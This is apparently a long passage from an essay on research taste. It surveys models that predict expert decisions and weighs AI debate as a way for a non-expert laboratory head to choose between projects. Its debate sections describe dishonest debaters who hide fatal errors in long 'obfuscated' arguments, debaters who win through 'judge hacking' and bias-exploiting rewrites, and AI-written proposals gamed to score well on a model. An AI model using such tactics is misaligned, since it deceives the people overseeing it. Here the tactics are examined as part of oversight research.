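In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published a study of 29 clinical psychologists who had judged, from personality-test scores, whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the scores to reproduce that psychologist's judgments as closely as possible. He did not use the true diagnoses to fit these formulas, yet they agreed with the diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists did, with an average correlation of 0.31 against 0.28.

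The psychologists may not have known how they combined the scores, but a simple weighted sum approximated their method well enough to outperform them. It probably did better because it gave each score the same weight for every patient, while a person's weights shift with tiredness, mood and the previous case.

Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, showed in 1979 that the exact weights mattered little. On the same patients, formulas with random weights averaged 0.30 as long as each score counted in the right direction, and a formula with equal weights reached 0.34. It mattered more to know which scores to use and whether each should raise or lower the prediction. Goldberg's psychologists got their scores from a printed test, but a research proposal doesn't come with scores. For project B, somebody first had to notice that the gaps between the errors were worth measuring.

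A formula of this kind also doesn't account for cases where the expert departs from it, which could reflect mistakes or skill that the formula misses. One way to find out is to train a more flexible model on the same decisions. Random mistakes are unpredictable, so if the flexible model predicts new cases better than the formula does, the formula has left out a regular pattern in the expert's decisions.

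### Programs, worded criteria and direct training

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, made this comparison on a large scale. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, along with what people had decided about them, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, a maintainer merged a code change or readers voted for a joke. They defined 42 prediction tasks, though their comparisons between tasks cover the 28 for which they had every model they needed. For each task they built three kinds of model:

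- The simplest uses programs that check a text automatically, for instance by running a code change's tests.
- The next adds criteria written in words, such as "every inference warranted" for a mathematical answer. A language model reads each text and scores it on each criterion.
- The full model also learns directly from the texts and the decisions, and nobody has to specify what it should look for.

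They scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that programs and words can capture is then

$$\text{articulable share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{programs and words}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}.$$

The articulability gap is the difference between the two AUCs. For paper acceptance at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the AUCs are 0.668 and 0.777, so the gap is 0.109. Measured above the chance level of 0.5, the first AUC is $0.168/0.277 \approx 61\%$ of the second.

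In code, mathematics, journalism and law, the share is typically at least 85%, although it drops to 72% for predicting which code changes a project will merge. In peer review, creative writing and humour, it ranges from 61% to 85%. Spangher and colleagues list humour among these harder fields but elsewhere call it highly articulable. The median for their humour tasks is 85%, the top of the lower range, so both descriptions fit. Humour is easy to put into words but hard to check automatically, because programs alone capture only about 30% of what makes a joke succeed.

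### Criteria that nobody found

The obvious objection is that the gap might close if someone thought of better criteria. Spangher and colleagues used four automatic methods to search for them in repeated rounds, then borrowed a technique that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If many of the criteria in the last round are new, many more probably remain. Let $G$ be the improvement from the criteria found so far and $\mu$ the proportion of new ones in the last round. The undiscovered criteria can then add at most about

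$$G \times \frac{\mu}{1-\mu},$$

provided that the search tends to find the most useful criteria first.

For votes on jokes, the search raised the AUC from 0.689 to 0.721, and 40% of the last round's proposals were new. The remaining criteria should therefore add no more than $0.032 \times 0.4/0.6 \approx 0.021$, for a total of at most 0.742. The full model scored 0.760, so a small gap remains. For the BBC's most-read articles, the same calculation adds about 0.065 to 0.778, which is more than enough to reach the full model's 0.823, so there may be no gap. The gap remained in four of the eight tasks for which this comparison was discussed.

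The estimate covers only what further rounds of the same search would find. Language models proposed the criteria or took them from public rubrics and guidelines, and no expert wrote a rubric for the study. The neonatal nurses described cues that were missing from the medical literature, and a search like this one could easily have missed them too. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that a rubric written by an expert in the field might capture what theirs did not.

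The result also depends on who applies the criteria. Programs alone reached an AUC of 0.612. When five language models scored the same stories on the same 45 criteria, the weakest raised the AUC only to 0.619, while the strongest raised it to 0.660. A criterion can therefore be clear to one reader and nearly useless to another. However, stronger readers seem unlikely to close the larger gaps, because on two other tasks, combining seven judges improved on the best single judge by only about 0.005.

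### What the peer-review figures show

Peer review is the closest of these fields to research taste. The models read abstracts and predicted three different outcomes.

| Outcome | Programs and words | Full model | Articulable share | Does the gap hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference selects the paper for a talk or spotlight | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% | Undiscovered criteria could close it |
| Conference accepts the paper | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% | Unclear, because irrelevant features may explain it |
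| Paper is highly cited for its venue and year | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% | Yes |

Spangher and colleagues adjusted the full model's acceptance predictions for features they considered irrelevant to quality. Its AUC fell to 0.654, below that of the model with stated criteria. The adjustment can also remove real signs of quality, so the drop does not prove that the full model's original advantage was spurious, but they do not treat that advantage as established. For citations, the full model's adjusted AUC was 0.773, still well above the 0.724 of the model with stated criteria.

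Spangher and colleagues also gave the model with stated criteria information about how well the most similar papers in its training data had done. On a sample of 478 papers, its AUC for predicting citations rose from 0.627 to 0.746, closing 46% of the gap with the full model. "Papers like this one tend to be cited a lot" is a reason that the laboratory head could understand and check against a database. The full model may have learned this pattern from thousands of papers, much as a senior researcher does. The same information made little difference to predictions of acceptance and none to predictions of spotlights.

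The researchers also asked two people what distinguished texts that scored high under the full model but not under the stated criteria. The two people mentioned clear writing, surprising endings and novelty, but adding such descriptions to the criteria never raised the AUC by more than 0.025. Someone can say that a paper is novel without being able to write a test for novelty that a reader without the background can apply.

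Across the 28 tasks, gaps were larger where more people took part in each decision, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Spangher and colleagues see this as a sign of Collins's collective tacit knowledge, but they concede in an appendix that the correlation mostly repeats another finding, that experts' selections are easier to put into words than crowds' votes. The pattern may also arise because editors and prize juries have to defend their choices, which encourages them to choose on grounds they can state, whereas nobody has to justify an upvote. If so, a laboratory that made its researchers justify every choice would get more legible choices, partly because the researchers would choose differently.

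Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the gaps, such as poorly worded criteria and weak methods of combining scores. The remaining gaps are still only differences between two models, and the researchers do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. The tasks also concern how people received finished work. The researcher who prefers project B has no results to judge from, unlike a reader who can tell from an abstract that a paper will be cited.

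### Learning from where papers were published

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, came closer to judging ideas before their results are known. They took recent articles in eight social sciences and reduced each to a short pitch that kept the research question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. Experts had sorted the journals into four tiers. The task was to predict the journal's tier from the pitch alone, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

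The researchers fine-tuned language models on several thousand older pitches per field to output a tier with no explanation. In management, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members.

| Who judged the 120 management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model, with four billion parameters | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of the experts, on the 89 pitches without a tie | 41.6% |
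| Fine-tuned model that reasons in writing first | 40.3% |
| Average expert | 36.2% |
| Average of 11 leading models from early 2026 | 31.1% |

The model that reasoned in writing was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it whenever its reasoning ended in the correct tier. Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgment is easier to pass on through examples than through chains of reasoning, citing the strawberry jam experiment. But they tried only one version of the reinforcement method, and a better version might have done as well as direct training.

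The comparison with people and untrained models also overstates the difference in judgment, because sorting pitches into tiers requires knowing where each tier begins and ends, as well as which pitches are better. Six of the 11 leading models never used the lowest tier, and one put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. The experts agreed moderately on the order of the pitches but hardly at all on the tiers. When the models only had to pick which of two pitches came from the higher tier, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1 from 76.0% to 84.3%. The head's choice between A and B is this kind of comparison, for which fine-tuning improved accuracy by about eight percentage points.

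### Fashion and prestige

Even a perfect score would show only that the model can predict where articles are published. Top journals may prefer certain topics and theoretical vocabulary for reasons unrelated to the value of the work. Each article's label is also based on the journal it appeared in, so a dull article in a famous journal counts as exceptional.

Gong and colleagues reply that if surface features gave the tier away, models without the training would have detected them. This is not convincing, because an untrained model may identify what a pitch is about without having learned which topics management journals currently favour. Training on thousands of labelled pitches is a good way to learn that.

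Their other tests gave mixed results. When they shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, which removed much of the academic phrasing, the larger fine-tuned model's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it had learned something about the ideas themselves. A smaller one fell from 57.5% to 33.3% and must have depended heavily on the wording. They also trained a model on articles from 2015 to 2020. It got 46.7% of the recent pitches right, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. Much of what it had learned was still useful, which is evidence that it hadn't learned only passing fashions. It could still have learned to recognize prestige, which can also last for decades.

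The 85.5% accuracy in psychology is another reason for suspicion. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies in which reviewers' verdicts on the same manuscript agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. If decisions about quality are that noisy, a model that reads only the idea should struggle to predict them. High accuracy would be easier to reach if the journal tiers also differed in something more consistent, such as subject matter. Gong and colleagues answer that many noisy decisions can add up to a consistent ranking of journals, but their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

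For project B, a model trained on publication records risks sharing the field's blind spots. A model trained on American geology journals of the 1930s would have learned that papers on continental drift did badly. The records also omit ideas that were never published. Gong and colleagues accept that such models may inherit a bias towards incremental work, and they propose using the models to sort submissions for human reviewers. The models' confidence is useful for this because it indicates which predictions are more likely to be right. Across the eight fields, the fine-tuned models were about 95% accurate on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, whereas the experts were no more confident in their correct answers than in their mistakes.

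### Citations and individual scientists

Citations avoid some of the problems with journal tiers, since they reflect how other researchers used a paper. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had received far more citations. They trained language models to read the titles and abstracts of both papers, reason in writing, and pick the more cited one. Their best model chose correctly for 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training, and for 83.1% of pairs published in 2025, after the papers in its training data.

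Reinforcement with written reasoning worked well here, although it had lagged behind direct training in the management study. The two studies differ in their labels, fields and formats, and neither shows that written reasoning is good or bad for research judgments in general. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% on the main test without this training. It may have memorised which papers became famous, or perhaps a capable general model has already learned most of what makes a paper popular. In one example, the trained model writes that optimisation algorithms stay useful for longer than ways of generating training data. The head could follow that argument, but it may not have determined the model's choice.

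Citations are biased towards crowded topics, so a model trained on them would probably favour project A, whose technique other groups already use.

All these models learn the taste of a whole field, while the head wants to understand one researcher. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare 15 pairs of proposals each. Their system scores every proposal on six named criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. It then predicts that a researcher will prefer A to B when

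$$\sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\,(a_k - b_k) + \text{adjustments from rules} > 0,$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the two proposals' scores and $w_k$ is the weight that this researcher gives to criterion $k$. The weights start from values learned across the field and change as the researcher makes choices. A rule covers judgments that fixed weights cannot express. It might say, for example, that novelty counts for less when a proposal includes no way to test its main claim.

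This is Goldberg's method with a language model supplying the scores, and much of it is legible. The head could read the senior researcher's weights and rules and see why the system predicts that the researcher will prefer B. Fan and colleagues report that researchers sometimes had opposite preferences about the same pair, and that the personal rules captured conflicts that changing the weights alone could not. But 15 choices are very few for estimating six weights and several rules, even with a starting point. And if the system found that the researcher values novelty twice as much as colleagues do, the head still wouldn't know whether that preference is wise.

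### What current agents choose

If an AI system has absorbed a field's taste, the research it proposes should reflect that taste. The benchmarks described earlier gave mixed results. The best model in TasteVal chose experiments better than human experts did, but the agents in rTaste showed no sign that they could identify their own best proposals.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents choose the same problems and methods as human researchers. They gave the agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. The agents' ideas resembled those papers only 18% as closely as the papers resembled one another, and their choice of literature only 26% as closely. The agents identified many of the same problems and motivations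 but seldom arrived at the same methods or research plans. Making the group of agents up to 17 times larger did not bring the resemblance near the human level.

Similarity to what researchers did next is a questionable measure of taste, because an agent with better ideas than the field would score badly. Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that no human paper resembled got the worst ratings, and AI proposals overall fell furthest behind the papers on likelihood of success. This makes it less plausible that the agents had found good directions others had overlooked. However, experts may undervalue unfamiliar ideas, and the six models tested included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

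### Teaching by example

People may be able to learn from a model that cannot explain its choices. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues reported in the journal PNAS that they had passed on ideas to four grandmasters from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that influenced its moves, and discarded those that were already common in human games or that another program could not learn from examples.

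The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in positions where one of these patterns mattered. They then studied similar positions along with the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally tried new positions. All four improved, though nobody had described the patterns to them in words. Four players are too few to rule out that the improvement came only from practice on unusual positions.

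This is knowledge that someone can show without stating it. Learning it also required exceptional pupils. A beginner shown the same positions would see a strange move and not know what to learn from it. If a model had learned to recognise promising anomalies, a laboratory could likewise show its researchers 50 that the model rated highly and 50 that it did not. Experienced researchers might learn to tell them apart, and might find words for the difference. The head, who has never worked in the area, probably would not.

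### What a silent prediction is worth

A model without reasons can still change what the head should do. In the earlier calculation, project B was the better choice if its chance of success was above about 12%. Suppose the head starts from 10%, and a model gives favourable ratings to 65% of the projects that go on to succeed and 35% of those that fail. If it rates B favourably, B's chance of success rises to

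$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.65}{0.1 \times 0.65 + 0.9 \times 0.35} \approx 17\%,$$

and she should fund B. An unfavourable rating would lower the chance to about 6%. She learns nothing about the anomaly in either case.

Her reason for funding B would then be the model's record, just as it might have been the senior researcher's record. The model's record is easier to check, because she can test the model on hundreds of old projects in an afternoon. But the record has to be for the kind of prediction she needs. Spangher, Gong and Tong's models have good records of predicting what people accept, publish and cite. The model described earlier, which predicted which of two research ideas would perform better in experiments, is closer to what she needs, but it compared single ideas whose results were already available. Nobody has a comparable set of outcomes for research directions that take years.

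A model that gives no reasons becomes riskier once other AI systems write proposals to score well on it. Stated criteria have a similar weakness. When Spangher and colleagues had models write many answers to the same prompt, the answer that scored best on the stated criteria ranked, on average, only around the 60th percentile under the full model, so choosing by the criteria lost some of what the full model had learned to reward. But the head can read the criteria and notice when proposals meet them only superficially. If proposals exploit a flaw in a model that gives no reasons, she may find out only when the projects fail.

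A model that predicts a researcher's taste can replace it without making it legible. Its correct predictions can still help people find the reasons behind that taste. When the model correctly rates an anomaly highly but none of the stated criteria identify it, an interviewer can ask the researcher about that case. The laboratory can then add any cue from the interview to the list of criteria and measure how much it narrows the gap in accuracy between the list and the model.

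## What a debate can convey to a judge who lacks the taste

A trained model could rate project B as promising, but it couldn't give the laboratory head its reasons. In a debate, two AI systems would have to give her reasons, and each would look for weaknesses in the other's case. This helps her to the extent that the argument ends in claims she can check. Most claims about B break down into smaller ones that she can check, but at least one does not.

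### A debate over projects A and B

Suppose one system argues for A and the other for B. The head already knows that B is the better choice if its chance of success is above about 12%. The debater for B claims the chance is higher than that and divides this claim into four parts. The debater for A challenges each part until neither side has anything to add.

| Claim about project B | Where the argument ends | How the head can settle it |
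|---|---|---|
| The errors are not random noise | The gaps between errors are equal in every run | Look at the plots |
| The equipment did not cause them | The gaps stay the same when the sampling rate changes | Pay for a one-day test |
| Nobody else is about to explain them | No recent paper mentions such errors | Search the literature |
| Explaining them would lead to something important | Anomalies like this usually lead somewhere | She has no way to |

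Suppose the plots and the test leave the judge 60% sure that the effect is real. B's chance of success then reaches 12% only if at least a fifth of real effects like this one turn out to be important, since $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. The debate has reduced a vague choice between two projects to a question about the size of that fraction, but she cannot tell whether it is 10% or 30%.

Splitting the last claim further doesn't help much, because the head then has six claims about resemblance that she can't judge instead of one. The debater for B names three anomalies that led to discoveries, and the debater for A names three that led nowhere. Each answers that the other's examples are not really like B.

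She would be better off with a complete list of cases. Irving and colleagues describe how to debate a statistic much like a count of primes, by repeatedly dividing the data. Say the laboratory has a list of 64 old anomalies that came from real effects, and one debater claims that 20 of them led to something important. If the debaters keep halving the list and following the half they disagree about, one anomaly remains after six divisions, and the head looks up what became of it. This works only if the debaters agree on which anomalies belong on the list and what counts as important, because she would need taste to settle a disagreement about either.

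### What the theory assumes about the judge

The theorem that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE treats the judge as a procedure that answers the final question correctly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) represents human judgment as an oracle, which gives the right answer whenever an algorithm consults it. Debate can then help the judge answer very large questions, but only if she answers the small ones correctly. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debate, Samuel Bowman says he hopes that any answer people rely on will lead back to something a human fully understands.

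The judge can sometimes reach a conclusion without understanding the terms. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of mathematics. The debaters agree that a certain functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who understands none of this can still conclude that the functor is unique. But Irving and colleagues doubt that this works for concepts people use without being able to formalise them. "Promising" is such a concept, so the head has no rule for working out what follows when an anomaly is promising.

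Irving and colleagues worry about conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, because a debate follows only one line of argument. They suggest letting one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. Debaters could also state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent could attack weak evidence only if the debater presenting it had overstated it. They expect the summary to work well when the strength of the evidence is the sum of its pieces, but are unsure about other cases.

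Evidence doesn't simply add up when the pieces are related. Suppose only 2% of anomalies lead to an important effect, and B's anomaly shows three signs, each of them three times as common among those that do. If the signs are independent within each group, B's chance of success is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 27}{0.02 \times 27 + 0.98} \approx 36\%.$$

If the three signs always occur together, they count as one sign, and the chance is about 6%. The head should fund B in the first case but not in the second, even though every statement about a single sign is the same in both. To tell which case she is in, she would need to know how often the signs occur together in anomalies that led nowhere.

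Bowkis and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem for debate and similar methods. They imagine ten papers that each suggest an AI system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. A debate could confirm every paper's findings and still leave the judge far too confident. They also point out that some of the smaller questions will be matters of judgment on which experts disagree. Splitting a question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, as three of the four claims about B are.

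### Knowing that an argument is wrong without finding the flaw

The judge may also decide wrongly because a debater has hidden a mistake in a long argument. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could not say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

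For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime by claiming that it has no factors below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without information about where the factors are, and nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of a large enough number.

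Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for doing the same in ordinary language. The debater picks a smaller claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if their answer were wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it supports their answer, then defend each of these arguments in the same way. The result is a large argument with a few false steps, and even the debater doesn't know where they are. If an argument has 100 steps and one is false, a judge who checks five at random will miss it 95% of the time. She can't treat length as a warning sign, because honest arguments can be just as long. Two honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up each had about 30 steps when less than half complete.

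In a debate over B, the system arguing for A might present a 60-step case that the power supply caused the errors. The senior researcher, who has seen many power faults, could be sure that this is not one and still be unable to find the false step. A debater with a sound argument can have a similar problem when the opponent insists that it has a flaw but can't point to one. The honest debater may know that the opponent could find a flaw if there were one, but know this only from "an intuition based on seeing many examples", which a debate can't convey to the judge. Barnes and Christiano separate knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from generalising over data, and say that debate checks only the first kind. A reply below their post gives the example of someone who has solved many physics problems and feels that one approach will get messy and another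 will be cleaner. Tsimerman's fear of number fields of growing degree was a feeling of this kind.

According to Barnes and Christiano, experts often have good reason to be 90% confident without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could verify at every step. The same can be true of AI systems. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation may be short in a form another AI system can judge but far too long to write out in a form a human can judge.

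### Debating with probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover–estimator debate so that an honest debater can win without finding the flaw. One system, the prover, defends an answer, while the other, the estimator, only states probabilities.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into a few smaller ones.
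3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims. The prover gains points if these imply that the earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, and loses points if they imply the opposite.
4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. A human judges the last claim, and the prover gains points for having said correctly whether the estimator's probability for it was too high or too low.

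Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have to find the false part. Here the estimator can give each part a 10% chance of being false. The prover must then pick a part for which this estimate is badly wrong, which it can't do reliably without knowing where the flaw is.

This suits research taste because the estimator never has to explain a probability. A system with the senior researcher's feel for power faults could assign low probabilities to the 60-step argument, and the prover would have to show that those probabilities were too low.

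The guarantee for honest provers requires that the prover can answer every smaller claim correctly, that the human judges the last claim correctly, and that the argument is stable. In a stable argument, small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong, for some small number $\rho$.

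Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two thirds of them did. With 12 studies, eight are favourable, and at least two of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each has a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the chance of that is at most $4\epsilon$, so 5% doubt about each study means at most 20% doubt about the conclusion. For an argument that needs all 20 of its steps, the same 5% could add up to complete doubt. A correct argument that is unstable in this way can lose, because the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. The protection against dishonest provers doesn't require stability. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original theorem that came from an earlier preprint's definition of stability.

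The estimator's effort also limits how finely a prover can split a claim. The bound on that effort includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts in each round. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten.

None of this helps when the human can't judge the final claim. Suppose the debate over B ends at "anomalies like this usually lead somewhere", and the head agrees with such claims 80% of the time because they sound reasonable. The estimator loses the fewest points by predicting 80%, even if such claims are true only 20% of the time, so the two systems would learn to predict her opinion rather than whether the claim is true.

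### Writing down the lessons of many cases

Another proposal, imitative generalisation, deals more directly with knowledge learned from examples. Beth Barnes discussed it as an addition to debate in an interview with Filan (2021). *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* starts from the problem that people who supervise a model need access to what it knows, but can train it only on questions that they can answer themselves. The proposed solution is to have AI search for a document of lessons, $z$, that people can read and use. The best document is the one with the highest value of

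$$P(z) \times \prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, z),$$

where $P(z)$ is how plausible people find the document, and $P(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability that people who have read it would give to the actual outcome $y_i$ of a past case $x_i$. People, or a model trained to imitate them, then use the document to judge new cases.

One possible lesson from the invented record of 40 anomalies in the discussion of interviews is that an anomaly has a 75% chance of being a real effect if the gaps are equal and a 25% chance if they aren't. This lesson gives the actual outcome a probability of 75% in 30 cases and 25% in the other ten, which makes the whole record about 190 times as probable as guessing 50% each time. Another lesson, "anomalies on odd-numbered pages of the notebook are real", might happen to be right in 33 of the 40 cases. If people who use it are 82.5% confident each time, the record is about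 52 times as probable under this lesson as under the first. A model trained only on outcomes might learn the rule about page numbers. Imitative generalisation selects the rule about gaps if people consider it more than 52 times as plausible as the rule about page numbers, which they surely would.

The method also avoids the risk that a model's explanation doesn't describe how it actually makes its predictions. Here people make the predictions using the document, so a lesson can improve the predictions only if people can apply it.

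Imitative generalisation makes demanding assumptions, and the essay calls it a research proposal rather than an algorithm. A useful document would contain many interdependent claims, and people find it hard to say how plausible even one claim is. It might be enough for them to judge, with help from AI systems, whether each change makes the document more plausible. *notes on learning the prior* treats the idea as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan.

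For research taste, the main assumption is that someone can write the lessons down in a form others can apply. Stated criteria did not fully match directly trained models, which suggests that a document could miss part of what there is to learn. The method also needs past outcomes. A laboratory could use it to write lessons about equipment faults, but has too few finished research directions to learn which effects were worth explaining.

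### What to put in place of the missing step

If the debate over B ends at a claim the head can't judge, the debaters could offer her something else to check.

| Offered instead | What the head can check | What she still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sample cases | What happened in each case | That someone chose the cases fairly and that they resemble B |
| The researcher's track record | Dates, predictions and results | That the record covers this kind of judgment |
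| A trained model's score | The model's accuracy on old projects | That B is similar enough to those projects |

Sample cases are the most informative because they are direct evidence of how often such anomalies lead somewhere, but a debater can easily misuse them. If 12 of 60 similar anomalies led somewhere, the debater for B could describe five of the 12 in detail without saying anything false. The head should therefore ask for a random sample. By the method used earlier for a single researcher's record, about 20 random cases would be enough to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 10% one.

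Somebody still has to decide which old anomalies resemble B. The senior researcher could pick them from the original plots, without explaining the choices, before anyone looks up the results. The head could then count how those cases turned out. This would give her a usable figure based on the researcher's sense of resemblance, provided the researcher did not remember how the cases ended.

The head should not rely on her own eye for this. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI evaluation, cites an argument that a judge who relies on what she perceives can confirm that two things differ but not that they are the same. If the head sees a difference between B's plot and the plot from an old loose cable, the plots do differ in some way, but if they look identical to her, an expert might still see a difference that matters.

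A track record is useful under the conditions already described, and more useful if it includes what the researcher said at the time. *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them* reports a laboratory experiment in which outsiders assessed the abilities of expert committee members. The assessments were considerably more informative when the outsiders saw the committees' statements as well as their decisions. Stated reasons can therefore help someone judge an expert even if they do not settle the question being debated.

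A model's score is the easiest of the three to test, but its value depends on whose judgments went into it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* compares AI judges that rank sources by quality. The rankings of a judge built with expert guidance correlated at 0.76 with the experts' consensus. Two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, built judges from a short task description and some examples without expert ratings, and the rankings of these judges correlated at 0.59 and 0.27 respectively. The comparison was preliminary, and it measured agreement with the experts without testing whether they were right.

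### Whether the judge needs to have done research

The head could also hand the decision to someone with more experience. *Can You Judge without Doing?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, is about when people can evaluate work they could not produce. Film critics judge camerawork without operating cameras, but many people fear that students who never write code will be unable to judge the code AI writes for them.

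The paper's remedy depends on what determines quality. If everything that matters is visible in the finished product, people can learn to judge it by practising on simulated examples. If quality also depends on how someone made it, evaluators need a record of the process. Where neither remedy is practical, the paper recommends that evaluators do a modest amount of the work themselves to calibrate their judgment. This framework makes predictions, but it is not evidence that the remedies work.

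A research proposal seems to be a product whose quality is partly hidden. The proposal for B may omit which explanations the researcher tried and dropped, or how many other anomalies they ignored. If so, the head should ask for the laboratory's logs as well as arguments, and might follow up two or three small anomalies herself. Those follow-ups could teach her how often equipment causes such anomalies, but not which effects deserve two years of work.

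Making an expert the judge can also weaken the benefit of their expertise. Rotterdam School of Management describes two studies of how people evaluate ideas. In the first, 139 people with different levels of expertise assessed new and familiar scholarly ideas. Expertise helped people recognise the new ones, but it helped less among those who had to make the decision. The researchers concluded that responsibility makes people less likely to choose novel ideas. A laboratory could ask an expert who isn't responsible for the budget how novel B is, and leave the decision to the head. But a novel idea isn't necessarily promising, so reluctance to choose new ideas may sometimes be sensible.

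### What debate experiments have tested

In most debate experiments, the judge lacks information but has the skill to use it. Irving and colleagues' first test, in 2018, used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time to a third program, the judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. But the judge had already learned to recognise digits from a few pixels. The head is more like a judge who can see the whole image but has never learned to read numbers.

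*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) reports the best-known test with people. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read, while debaters who had read the stories argued for different answers and could show the judges short quotations. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In 46% of the judges' mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, so better debaters might raise the judges' accuracy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than a single adviser, but that was a 2023 model.

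These judges could understand a quotation as soon as they saw it. They never had to weigh evidence that only someone with long experience could interpret.

More recent results give reasons for caution. A research update from July 2026 reports that training models on debate games made their proposed answers more accurate but also led to "judge hacking", in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied such weaknesses in people. They had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, to be full of jargon, to include logical fallacies, or to keep returning to whatever the judge had heard first. Each of 369 participants read one of 68 debates and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect.

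The rewriting moved judgments towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). It helped a side whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The average may overstate how well such tricks usually work, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the rewriting had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge.

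The participants were not accurate to begin with. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so about six in ten chose the first speaker either way. But each story always had the same speaking order, and with only four stories, the first speakers may have had the more convincing cases by chance. Among people who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This suggests that the head should give most weight to the branches of the debate that end in a plot or a test, though people who are better at solving mysteries may also be more likely to mention physical evidence.

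Liu and colleagues note that debates about science might turn out differently. Carro and colleagues studied debates that come closer to research, about little-known scientific developments, but the judges had to work out what was true rather than what was worth pursuing.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a debate helps an outsider choose the better of two research directions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on questions that experts can answer and outsiders cannot, or on finished research too recent for the AI systems to have learned about. A laboratory could take pairs of finished projects and give the debaters only the proposals and data that existed at the start. Some outsiders would read only the proposals, others would also read a debate, and a third group would get the debate and a random sample of similar past projects. Experts would judge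 the same pairs. If the debate helped experts but not outsiders, the arguments would contain reasons that only experts could weigh. If the sample brought outsiders up to the experts' level, the outsiders would mainly have lacked a sense of how often such projects succeed.

Projects that last a few months could supply enough pairs for this. Research directions would be much harder to test, because someone would have to pursue both directions in a pair for years before anyone could score the verdicts.
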